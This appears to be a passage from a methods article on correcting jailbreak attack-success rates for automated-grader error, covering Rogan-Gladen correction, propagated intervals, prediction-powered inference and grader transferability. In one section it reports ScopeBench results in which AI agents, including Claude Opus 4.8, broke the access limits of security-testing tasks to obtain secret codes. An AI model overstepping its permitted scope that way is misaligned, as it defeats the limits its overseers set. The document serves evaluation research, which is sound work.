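JADES had slightly higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate on JailMeter-Eva than on the other set, but its precision was about eight points lower because harmful responses were less common. Mu's version of the JailbreakBench grader had an accuracy of 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva but a precision of only 64.7%. If a team used either grader's precision on one set to correct results on the other, the corrected rate would be wrong.

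For the HarmBench classifier, the shortcut and the full correction give about the same result only when the raw rate is near 50%, which is close to the 53% of the labelled set that the classifier flagged.

| Raw ASR | Rogan-Gladen correction | Raw ASR × 0.835 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7% (not valid) | 8% |
| 30% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 86% | 86% | 72% |
| 95% | 97% | 79% |

The shortcut always lowers the rate, so it moves the 95% in the wrong direction. For a raw ASR of 10%, the full formula gives a negative rate, which shows that the error rates don't fit the run. The shortcut hides this mismatch because a fixed multiplier can never produce a negative number, so its answer looks reasonable.

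The shortcut also doesn't correct for harmful responses that the grader misses. This matters little for the HarmBench classifier, which misses under 3% of them, but a lot for the three general-purpose language models that Gao prompted to grade the same 596 responses. The false positive rates, J and raw rates below are derived the same way as the classifier's counts.

| Grader | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Raw rate | Raw rate × precision |
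|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 0.81 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 0.52 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.16 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The true rate is 45.3% in every row, since the responses and human labels are the same. The raw rates run from 3% to 53%. Multiplying by precision brings the classifier's rate close to the true rate, but it moves the other three further away, because their raw rates were already too low. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction does not fix low recall. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the three language models, so better wording might have raised their recall.

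Dividing by sensitivity as well would add back the harmful responses the grader missed. For Phi-3.5-mini, this gives 36.2% × 0.810 / 0.648 = 45.3%. This works only if precision and sensitivity are both measured on the responses being corrected, but then the labels already give the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this problem by using specificity in place of precision.

The full correction recovers 45.3% from each of the four raw rates, but only because the error rates come from the same responses. On new responses it would be far less dependable for the weakest graders, because dividing by J turns one extra percentage point in the raw rate into about 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 1.2 for the HarmBench classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error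 than the raw one, even when it removes bias. Lee and colleagues found that, for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the number of human labels needed before the corrected rate is sure to be less biased than the raw one grows with 2q/(2q − 1)². This quantity is more than ten times as large at q = 0.6 as at q = 0.9.

### A benchmark that applies the correction

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports corrected rates next to the uncorrected ones. The benchmark gives AI agents 30 security-testing tasks, with limits on what they may touch. An agent can find the secret code that completes a task only by breaking those limits, so handing in the code proves a violation. Agents did this in 227 of 1,440 runs. A language-model grader read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331.

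To measure the grader's errors, an expert labelled 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and in none of the others, so the estimated sensitivity is 100%. Flagged runs make up half of the sample but only 27% of all 1,213 runs, so the sample's raw false positive rate of 14/64, or 22%, is too high. Caldwell and colleagues therefore reweighted the counts. In the sample, 14 of the 50 flagged runs, or 28%, were false positives. If the same share of all 331 flagged runs were false positives, and none of the 882 unflagged runs contained a violation, the grader wrongly flagged about 93 of 975 runs without violations, a false positive rate of 9.5%.

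The HarmBench counts need the same adjustment. If the classifier's raw rate on the full pool of responses were 20%, for example, the false positive rate would fall from 16% to about 4%, and sensitivity from 97% to about 89%. A raw ASR of 30% would then stay at about 30% after correction instead of dropping to 17%, so how a team selects responses for labelling can matter as much as the correction.

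Claude Opus 4.8 had 180 runs on ScopeBench. The agent handed in the code in 17 of them, and the grader flagged 37 of the other 163, or 22.7%. The correction reduces this to (0.227 − 0.095) / 0.905, or 14.6%, which is about 24 runs. The estimated number of violations falls from 54 to about 41, and the share of runs in which the model respected the limits rises from 70.0% to 77.4%. Caldwell and colleagues report 70.0% as their main result and the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the result depends on grader error.

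For Trinity Large Thinking, one of their eight models, the corrected rate falls just below 0. The grader flagged 16 of its 172 remaining runs, or 9.3%, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false positives alone. Caldwell and colleagues restrict corrected rates to between 0 and 1, so this one becomes 0, and the published share of runs in which the agent stayed within its limits rises from 86.7% to 95.6%. The higher figure counts only the 8 runs in which the agent handed in the code as violations and treats all 16 flagged runs as false alarms. Some of the 16 may well be real violations, which a person could check by reading them.

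## How wide should the interval be once grader error is counted?

A corrected rate depends on three estimates: the raw rate, the grader's specificity and its sensitivity. Each comes from a limited number of responses and would differ a little with another sample. The sampling interval reflects only the uncertainty in the raw rate. A propagated interval carries the uncertainty in all three estimates through the correction, so it is usually wider. It is centred on the corrected rate instead of the raw one.

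### The variance formula

Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate with the delta method, a standard approximation based on how far a result moves when each of its inputs changes slightly. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, the movements are as follows:

- One extra point in the raw rate raises the corrected rate by 1/J points.
- One extra point of specificity raises it by (1 − corrected rate)/J points, because fewer of the grader's positives are then false.
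- One extra point of sensitivity lowers it by (corrected rate)/J points, because fewer harmful responses are then missing from the count.

Squaring each movement, multiplying it by the variance of its input and adding the results gives

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − c)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + c² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J².

Here r is the raw rate, c the corrected rate, sp the specificity and se the sensitivity. The sample sizes are n graded responses in the test, m₀ responses labelled harmless and m₁ responses labelled harmful. The 95% interval is c plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

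The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling variance, which shrinks as the benchmark grades more responses. The second comes from measuring specificity on only m₀ harmless responses. Its weight, (1 − c)², is close to 1 for a model that resists most attacks, since nearly all of that model's responses could become false positives. The third comes from measuring sensitivity on m₁ harmful responses, and for the same model it is close to zero. The second and third terms shrink only with more human labels, however many test responses the benchmark grades.

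Dividing by J² widens the interval. The HarmBench classifier has a J of about 0.81, so its interval becomes 1.2 times as wide. Among the general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as graders, the interval becomes 1.9 times as wide for Phi-3.5-mini and about 6 times as wide for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The HarmBench classifier with 400 responses

Suppose the HarmBench classifier grades 400 responses and flags 120, a raw rate of 30%. The counts derived from Gao's figures are 52 false positives among 326 harmless responses and 7 misses among 270 harmful ones, which give a corrected rate of 17.2%. The three terms in the brackets are then:

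| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 graded responses | 0.000525 | 65% |
| 326 labelled harmless responses | 0.000282 | 35% |
| 270 labelled harmful responses | 0.000003 | 0.3% |

The variance terms add up to 0.000809. The square root is 0.0284, and dividing by J gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The propagated interval is 17.2% plus or minus 6.8 points, or about 10% to 24%.

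The sampling interval for the same 400 verdicts is 25.5% to 34.5%. The two intervals do not overlap, because the sampling interval is still centred on the share of responses the classifier flags.

Grading more responses would narrow the interval only to a limit. With an unlimited number, the first term would fall to zero, but the other two would still leave about 4 percentage points either way. The sampling interval would shrink to zero width at 30%.

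### An adjustment for small samples

The plain formula can understate the uncertainty when a grader makes few or no errors on the labelled set. In ScopeBench, for example, the grader's estimated sensitivity of 100% comes from only 36 violations. That makes se(1 − se) zero, so the formula treats the sensitivity as known exactly. But 36 hits out of 36 are also compatible with a true sensitivity of 95%.

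Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel (2014) developed for disease surveys, which deals with this by adding a few imaginary observations. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Add 1.92 positive and 1.92 negative verdicts to the graded responses. (The 1.92 is half of 1.96².)
2. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the labelled harmless responses, and the same to the labelled harmful ones.
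3. Recalculate r, sp, se, J and c from the enlarged counts, and put them into the variance formula with the enlarged sample sizes.
4. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [c × se(1 − se)/m₁ − (1 − c) × sp(1 − sp)/m₀].
5. Replace any end below 0 with 0 and any end above 1 with 1.

With the ScopeBench counts, the sensitivity becomes 37/38, or 97.4%, and its term is no longer zero. With the HarmBench counts, the adjustment only moves the interval from 10.4–24.1% to 10.2–24.0%, because the labelled set has hundreds of responses of each kind. Lee and colleagues have published a short Python function that does the whole calculation from the three rates and three sample sizes.

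The next table repeats the calculation for higher raw rates, again with 400 graded responses.

| Raw rate | Sampling interval | Corrected rate | Propagated interval (Lang-Reiczigel) | Margin left with unlimited graded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.5% to 34.5% | 17.2% | 10.2% to 24.0% | ± 4.1 points |
| 60% | 55.2% to 64.8% | 54.1% | 47.5% to 60.4% | ± 2.6 points |
| 90% | 87.1% to 92.9% | 90.9% | 86.5% to 95.2% | ± 2.2 points |

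At a raw rate of 60%, the propagated and sampling intervals partly overlap, and at 90% the propagated interval contains the sampling interval. The classifier's false positives and misses nearly cancel at 90%, so the correction barely changes the estimate, but the propagated interval is still about one and a half times as wide as the sampling interval. The labelling uncertainty comes almost entirely from the false positive rate at a raw rate of 30% and from the sensitivity at 90%.

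The method breaks down at a raw rate of 10%. The corrected rate is about −7%, and the Lang-Reiczigel interval runs from about −14% to −1%. Step 5 then sets both ends to zero, so the published interval would be "0% to 0%", which looks even more certain than a bare 0%. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to adjust until someone has checked whether the error rates apply.

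### How often the intervals are right

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%. Lee and colleagues checked this by simulation, using a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 experiments for each rate. Each experiment had 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled responses, split evenly between the two labels.

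The sampling interval around the raw rate had near-zero coverage at all but a few true rates, while the propagated interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. For example, at a true rate of 50%, this grader's raw rate is about 60%. With 1,000 responses, the sampling interval extends only 3 points either way, so it almost never reaches 50%. Its coverage is good only near a true rate of 75%, where the grader's two kinds of error cancel out. At a true rate of 70%, coverage has fallen to about 70%.

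Reliable coverage requires a wider interval. At a true rate of 50%, the propagated interval in this simulation extends about 10 points either way, making it more than three times as wide as the sampling interval. Lee and colleagues got similarly wide intervals from real data. They used GPT-4.1-mini to predict human votes in Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses, and estimated the grader's error rates from a random tenth of the votes. Over 100 random splits, the intervals for six models' win rates had 95% to 99% coverage but were 18 to 27 points wide from end to end.

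Flor and colleagues ran a broader test, simulating about a million disease surveys with many combinations of true rate, test accuracy and sample size. Most of the older intervals they tried treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, and these had coverage well below 95%. So did the interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978, which accounts for uncertainty in the error rates but uses a plain normal approximation. The Lang-Reiczigel interval had coverage of about 95% or slightly above.

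A Bayesian interval did about equally well and was slightly shorter. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and represents sensitivity and specificity as ranges of values that fit the labelled data. Because it never considers rates below 0% or above 100%, it cannot collapse to "0% to 0%". It can still hide a mismatch, because an analyst who sees a small positive estimate with a sensible-looking interval has less reason to suspect the error rates than one who sees −7%.

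Both sets of simulations assume that the grader (or medical test) has the same error rates on the labelled set as in the test being corrected, and the 95% coverage depends on that assumption. The assumption is doubtful in the HarmBench example because of how Mazeika and colleagues selected the labelled responses. When the error rates are reweighted for a pool that was 20% positive, the delta method gives an interval of about 25% to 36%, entirely above the 10% to 24% interval calculated from the unweighted counts. Intervals of this kind don't account for the possibility that the analyst has used the wrong error rates.

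### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by generating many alternative versions of the data, applying the correction to each, and measuring the spread of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the May 2026 study in which a GPT-5.4 grader matched criticisms from different peer reviewers, used this method with 82 scientific papers. Each of its 10,000 rounds resampled the papers, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction.

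Translated to a jailbreak benchmark, the recipe is:

1. Pick requests at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original list. Some requests will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the responses to each chosen request together, and calculate the raw rate.
2. Draw a new sensitivity. If the grader caught 263 of 270 harmful responses, draw the number of catches from a binomial distribution with 270 trials and a success probability of 263/270, then divide by 270. Do the same for specificity.
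3. Calculate the corrected rate from these three numbers.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

For the HarmBench example with 400 unrelated responses, the bootstrap should give nearly the same interval as the formula, about 10% to 24%. The bootstrap is more useful when the data don't match the formula's assumptions, one of which is that the labelled responses are separate from the test responses. If a team labels a sample of the test run, it can resample requests together with their labels and recalculate everything in each round. If the team chose responses for labelling by the grader's verdict, step 2 should redraw the share of harmful responses separately for the labelled positives and negatives, then convert these shares to sensitivity and specificity with the appropriate weights.

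Step 2 can produce a J of zero or less when the grader is weak or the labelled set is small. With a tenth of the labels (27 harmful and 33 harmless responses), Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest of Gao's graders, would have a J of zero or less in about one draw in five. The correction then divides by zero or, if J is negative, turns a higher raw rate into a lower corrected one.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery that uses the same correction, advises against discarding the rounds in which the grader looks uninformative, because doing so makes the result look more certain than it is. If the validation data can't rule out that the classifier is useless, they don't determine the corrected value, and the paper recommends saying so or reporting only the bounds that the data can justify. Flor and colleagues did exclude such cases from their simulation, reasoning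 that nobody would use a test that had failed its validation, but this removed only 21 of a million data sets.

### Several responses to the same request

The first term of the variance formula assumes independent responses, so it is too small when a benchmark tries several attacks on each request. A standard correction is to multiply the term by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same request.

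Suppose the 400 responses in the HarmBench example come from 100 requests with four attacks each, and ρ is 0.5. The multiplier is then 2.5, so the 400 responses carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. The propagated interval widens from about 10–24% to about 8–27%. The bootstrap needs no separate estimate of ρ, because step 1 keeps the responses to each request together.

The labelled set can have the same problem, which is easier to overlook there. SORRY-Bench has 4,400 test labels, ten for each of 440 requests. If its grader tends to misjudge responses to a particular request, those ten labels provide much less information than ten labels on different requests. With a correlation of 0.2 between the errors, the 4,400 labels would provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Step 2 of the recipe does not account for this, so an analyst with grouped labels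 should resample the labelled requests instead of drawing from a binomial distribution.

The interval also depends on whether the published percentage is a share of individual answers or a share of requests with at least one success among several attempts, which Nguyen and colleagues ask benchmarks to specify. In the second case, n is the number of requests, however many responses the grader read. The error rates must also be for whole requests, because a 1% false positive rate per response can grow to almost 40% per request over fifty attempts. Using 1% would make the corrected rate far too high and the interval far too narrow.

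### When the raw rate is the better estimate

Correcting for grader error removes bias but adds variance. The raw rate therefore sometimes has a smaller mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias) than the corrected rate, as Greiner warned epidemiologists in 2003. *Does It Always Help to Adjust for Misclassification of a Binary Outcome* (2005) makes the same point about logistic regression, using simulations based on data about agricultural injuries. Greiner and Gardner wrote in *Application of diagnostic tests in veterinary epidemiologic studies* (2000) that uncertain estimates of sensitivity and specificity often limit such adjustments.

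The raw rate has a smaller mean squared error than the corrected rate when its squared bias is less than the variance added by the correction, which the variance formula gives. This happens, for example, when the true rate is close to the point where the grader's errors cancel, because there is little bias to remove. For the HarmBench classifier, with 400 graded responses and the derived counts, the raw rate is the better estimate at true rates between about 76% and 94%. Outside that range, the corrected rate is better, often by a wide margin. At a true rate of 17%, the raw rate is on average about 13 points too high, while the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.5 points.

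The other case is an accurate grader with very few labels. In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues analyse, the rapid test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the estimate is consistent with a single false positive. Correction lowers the estimated HIV rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four fifths of its variance comes from estimating specificity on those 32 people. If the true rate were 2.4%, the raw rate would be about 2.9 points too high with a standard error of 1.5 points, giving a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 3.3 points. The corrected rate's typical error would be 3.7 points, so correction would make the estimate slightly worse, at least before replacing negative results with zero.

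The corrected rate can be preferable to the raw rate even when the grader is weak, because a weak grader can bias the raw rate as much as it adds noise to the corrected one. On Gao's labelled responses, grading with Qwen2.5-3B gives a raw rate of 3% when the true rate is 45%. With 400 new responses, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 21 points and an interval of roughly 5% to 86%. That interval is nearly useless, but the raw rate is worse because it is 42 points too low.

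The raw rate's sampling interval can mislead even when the raw rate has the smaller mean squared error. In the HIV survey, the Wilson interval around the raw 5.3% runs from about 3% to 9% and excludes the corrected estimate of 2.4%. The propagated interval runs from 0% to just under 10%, and that width is fair because 32 people can establish little about the test's false positives.

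## Can other estimators get more from the same human labels?

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the run being scored, the labels also give a direct estimate of the true rate, which the correction does not use. Other estimators use both kinds of information and usually give narrower intervals from the same labels, but most need new labels for every model.

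### Subtracting the grader's average error

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues start from the grader's average on the unlabelled responses and add a correction for its average error on the labelled ones:

corrected rate = grader's rate on unlabelled responses + (human rate − grader's rate, both on labelled responses).

Suppose a run has 2,000 responses and people label a random 200 of them, judging 40 harmful. The grader flags 36 of those 40 and 16 of the 160 harmless ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 26% of the labeled responses in total, 6 points more than the human rate of 20%. It also flags 522 of the other 1,800 responses, or 29%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the 6-point overstatement from this 29%, which gives an estimated harmful rate of 23%.

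The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (grader label − human label)/200 + variance of grader labels/1,800),

which is 4.8 points here. The 200 human labels alone would give 20% plus or minus 5.5 points.

Prediction-powered inference requires no minimum grader quality. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions widen the confidence interval but leave it valid, provided that the predictions are independent of the labelled data. HarmBench's labelled set would break that condition because the benchmark's creators also used it to tune their grader, so the correction would probably be too small.

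### Tuning the weight on the grader

With a bad enough grader, plain PPI does worse than the human labels alone, since the grader's noise enters every difference between the two labels. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, to control how much the grader counts:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled responses + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled responses − grader's rate on labelled responses).

In the example, the grader's rate is 3 points higher on the unlabelled responses than on the labelled ones. Some of that gap probably arose because the labelled sample happened to contain less harm than the rest of the run, and λ sets how much of it to add to the human rate. With λ at 0 the formula ignores the grader, and with λ at 1 it is plain PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

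λ = n/(n + m) × covariance of grader and human labels / variance of grader labels,

for n unlabelled and m labelled responses. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes this weight as closely related to the correlation between the two sets of labels. It is 0.60 here, so the estimate is 20% + 0.60 × 3%, or 21.8%.

Chen and colleagues get the same answer with an estimator based on the *efficient influence function*, a tool from statistical theory for finding the lowest variance an estimator can achieve. With yes-or-no labels, this means applying the harm rates in the labelled sample to the whole run. Of the 52 labelled responses the grader flagged, 36 were harmful (69.2%), as were 4 of the 148 it passed (2.7%). The grader flagged 574 responses in the whole run and passed 1,426, so the estimate is about 397 + 39 = 436 harmful responses, or 21.8%. Gao also recommended multiplying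 by precision, but here the precision comes from the run itself and the estimate adds back the harm the grader missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is the formula above with λ set to 1/J, which is 1.25 in this example.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | ± 5.5 points |
| PPI++ or influence-function estimator | 0.60 | 21.8% | ± 4.0 points |
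| Plain PPI | 1 | 23.0% | ± 4.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.25 | 23.8% | ± 5.8 points |

On this run, Rogan-Gladen has a wider margin than the human labels alone, so using the grader made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are 90%, Rogan-Gladen has a wider margin than the same number of human labels alone when the true rate is below about 17% or above about 83%, even with unlimited graded responses. If both are under about 85%, its margin is wider at every true rate.

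Chen and colleagues proved that the ordering in the table holds generally for large samples. PPI++, the influence-function estimator and maximum likelihood have the same variance, plain PPI has a larger one, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest, unless the grader is perfect. In their simulations of 2,000 responses, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

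They also tried real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. With a random tenth of the votes as labels, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The graders were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The labelled tenth was only 41 to 49 votes, but those votes alone would have given an interval of about 25 points. PPI++ had the narrowest intervals of the three estimators mainly because it gives a weak grader little weight. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so its intervals widen as the grader gets worse.

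### What has to stay the same

The comparisons so far assume that people labelled a random sample of the run. Benchmarks more often have an old labelled set collected from other models and attacks, which can reverse the ranking of the estimators.

Lee and colleagues simulated this with a grader whose sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70%. They held the true rate in the test at 50% and varied it between 25% and 75% in the labelled set, without changing the grader's error rates. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but plain PPI became biased. So did an estimator that, like the influence-function one, applies the labelled set's share of harmful responses among the grader's positives and among its negatives.

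The size of the bias follows from the formula with λ. On average, the estimate is off by

(1 − λJ) × (true rate in the labelled set − true rate in the run).

Rogan-Gladen sets λ to 1/J, which makes the first bracket zero. J is 0.6 in Lee and colleagues' simulation, so if the true rate were 50% but the rate in the labelled set were 25%, plain PPI would give about 40%, and the estimator based on shares among positives and negatives would give about 32%. PPI++ usually has a smaller λ than plain PPI, which narrows its interval but makes it more vulnerable to this shift.

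Reusing HarmBench's labelled set would cause this kind of bias. About 45% of its responses are harmful. If a new model's true rate were 5% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, plain PPI would give about 12%, PPI++ about 19%, and Rogan-Gladen 5%.

| Method | What must match between the labelled set and the run | Unbiased if only the true rate differs? | Works for graded scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
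| Human labels alone | The true rate | No | Yes |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | Yes | No |
| Plain PPI | The grader's average error | No | Yes |
| PPI++ | The average of the human label minus λ times the grader's label | No | Yes |
| Influence-function estimator | The share truly harmful among positives, and among negatives | No | Yes |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The true rate, sensitivity and specificity, with both error rates inside the chosen bounds | No | No |
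| Bayesian regression | Whatever grader effects the analyst's model treats as constant | Depends on the model | Yes |

In practice, everything in the table except Rogan-Gladen and some regression models needs labels from the system being scored. With 200 labels per set, a leaderboard of ten models would need 2,000 labels for PPI++ but could use only 200 for Rogan-Gladen. Those 200 are enough only if the grader's error rates are the same for all ten models, which the labels can't establish if they all come from one model. Labels from each model's own run remove the need for this assumption, because they measure the grader's errors on that model.

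### Adding assumptions about the grader

When labels are very scarce, an analyst can reduce the variance further by setting bounds on the estimates of the grader's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this with constrained maximum likelihood in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method finds the true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the two grader rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled set. In the 2,000-response example, where the grader caught 36 of 40 harmful responses, sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 82% and 94%.

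If the bounds exclude the real error rates, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the analyst fixes each rate at a single value, and found that a wrong false positive rate causes most of the bias when failures are rare. Bounding the error rates can still give a more accurate estimate when there are few labels and variance is the bigger problem, but with enough labels the unconstrained method is more accurate.

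One of their tests used SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to estimate how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe text, with Llama-3.3-70B as the grader. Bounding the grader's overall error rates cut the mean squared error by around 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, about the same improvement as adding a tenth more labels. Grouping the responses by the grader's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, cut it by more than 30% when labels were few. This suggests that knowing where a grader errs helps more than bounding its overall error rates.

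Regression models can address that question directly. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put human and automated grades into one Bayesian model. For yes-or-no labels, a version would be

log-odds of a "harmful" label = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect.

The grader effect measures whether the automated grader is generally harsher or more lenient than people, and the last term measures whether that differs between the models being scored. Analysts can add terms for response length or for individual requests. The result is a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single corrected percentage.

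In one of the paper's examples, the graders' agreement is worse than chance. After removing each grader's constant tendency to score high or low, agreement rises substantially, which shows that most of the disagreement was systematic. But every example in the paper uses simulated data. A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, claims to detect, quantify and correct grader biases, and again demonstrates this on simulated examples. The models are useful for diagnosing a grader, but these papers don't show how much closer the models would bring a real benchmark's measured rate to the true rate.

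### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that better statistics can achieve only so much. Suppose people label a random sample of the run and the grader scores an unlimited number of further responses. Then no unbiased estimator that uses only the two sets of labels can do better than if the number of human labels were multiplied by

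1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between grader and human labels. PPI++ reaches this ceiling. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half whenever the grader's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case 100 human labels plus any amount of automated grading are worth at most 200 human labels.

In a safety benchmark, the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe, so the condition holds when the share of responses the grader mislabels is at least as large as the share that are harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the grader flags all 50 along with 50 harmless ones. It agrees with people on 95% of responses and misses no harmful ones, but half of the responses it flags are harmless, and only a person can tell which. With the grader's labels, each human label is worth 1.9 human labels used alone.

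Dorner and colleagues suggest that their limit may not hold where judging is much easier than the task itself. Safety grading may be such a case, since recognising working malware instructions looks easier than resisting every trick that might elicit them. Results from the best recent graders give this some support. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a grader with 97.27% accuracy on 330 human-labelled responses, none of them refusals. By Mu's figures, 22% of those responses are harmful, so harmful responses outnumber the grader's errors by about eight to one. However those errors divide between false positives and false negatives, each human label used with the grader would be worth between six and seven used without it.

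That advantage shrinks as models get safer. A grader with 97% sensitivity and specificity multiplies the value of human labels by about 6 when 22% of responses are harmful, but only by 1.6 when 2% are. However, graders may also make fewer errors if models get safer by refusing more often. They rarely misread a flat refusal, because recognising one takes much less judgement than deciding whether a long, evasive answer would help an attacker.

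The GCG experiment by Wan and colleagues allows a check on real graders because every response has a human label. The true rate was 4.6%. The last column is calculated from the published error counts.

| Grader | Share of responses mislabelled | Most that each human label could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Phrase matching | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 2.6% | 1.8 |
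| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 3.1% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.7% | 1.04 |

The factor-of-two limit formally applies only to OpenAI Moderation, the only one of the five graders that mislabels more than 4.6% of the responses. Of the other four, only Llama Guard 3 clearly exceeds two. The estimates are rough because they depend on 48 harmful responses, but they suggest that a factor of about two is a realistic expectation on fairly robust models even where the theorem doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues found much the same outside safety. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, yes-or-no grading exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

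The proof covers only unbiased estimators, so it doesn't rule out the gains from Shen and colleagues' constraints. It also assumes that all the human labels come from the model being scored, so it doesn't limit how many labels Rogan-Gladen can save by reusing those from other models.

### Scores instead of yes or no

Rogan-Gladen can't correct StrongREJECT's graded scores, because it needs a sensitivity and a specificity, which are defined for yes-or-no labels. An analyst could turn the scores into such labels with a cut-off, but that would measure something different from the benchmark's mean score.

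PPI needs no change. The corrected score is the grader's mean score on the unlabelled responses plus the average of human score minus grader score on the labelled ones. With StrongREJECT's published labelled set, this would subtract the grader's bias of 0.012. But the grader scores useless answers about 0.04 too high, so for a model that gives almost only useless answers, this would remove less than a third of the error. Human labels on a sample of that model's own responses would give the right correction.

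The influence-function estimator can get more from the same human labels by learning the average human score for each grader score. This helps when the two scales don't line up, for example when the average human score rises much more between grader scores of 0.25 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.75. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader with three possible ratings and a continuous true score. All the corrected methods had about the right coverage, but as the relationship between the scales became less linear, flexible versions of the influence-function estimator gave the narrowest intervals and plain PPI the widest.

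Dubois and colleagues' regression models handle ordered scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, without assuming equal steps between them. They treat each rating as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimate the boundaries from the data. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the work, adds that the same approach can model counts, such as the number of mistakes in a response.

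A grader's probability can be useful even when the human label is only yes or no. Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU answers with the probability it assigned to each answer. This made each human label worth more for every model they tested, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the grader, a label was still worth less than two labels used without the grader. A jailbreak benchmark whose grader produces a probability could therefore get more from its human labels by using that probability instead of rounding it to a verdict.

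## Do a grader's error rates carry over to new attacks and models?

The Rogan-Gladen correction can use one set of human labels for many models only if the grader's false positive and miss rates are the same on all of them. These rates often change with the attack, the target model and the topic of the request, sometimes so much that a correction using rates measured in a different setting makes the result less accurate.

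### Why the rates move

A grader's false positive rate is an average over all harmless responses, so it depends on how many of them are hard to grade. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of flat refusals but 30% of evasive answers that look like help. The team validating the grader wants difficult cases, so it makes half of the harmless responses in its labelled set evasive and measures a false positive rate of about 15%. In a run against a robust model, 95% of the harmless responses are flat refusals and the other 5% are evasive, so the same grader's false positive rate is about 2%.

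If the raw rate in that run is 20% and the grader's sensitivity is 95%, correcting with the measured false positive rate of 15% gives a true rate of 6%. That is about a third of the 19% we get by using the run's own false positive rate of 2%.

A grader's sensitivity also depends on the mix of responses, because blunt compliance is easier to spot than a harmful answer with disclaimers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changes that leave a response just as harmful, such as a different style, can raise a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

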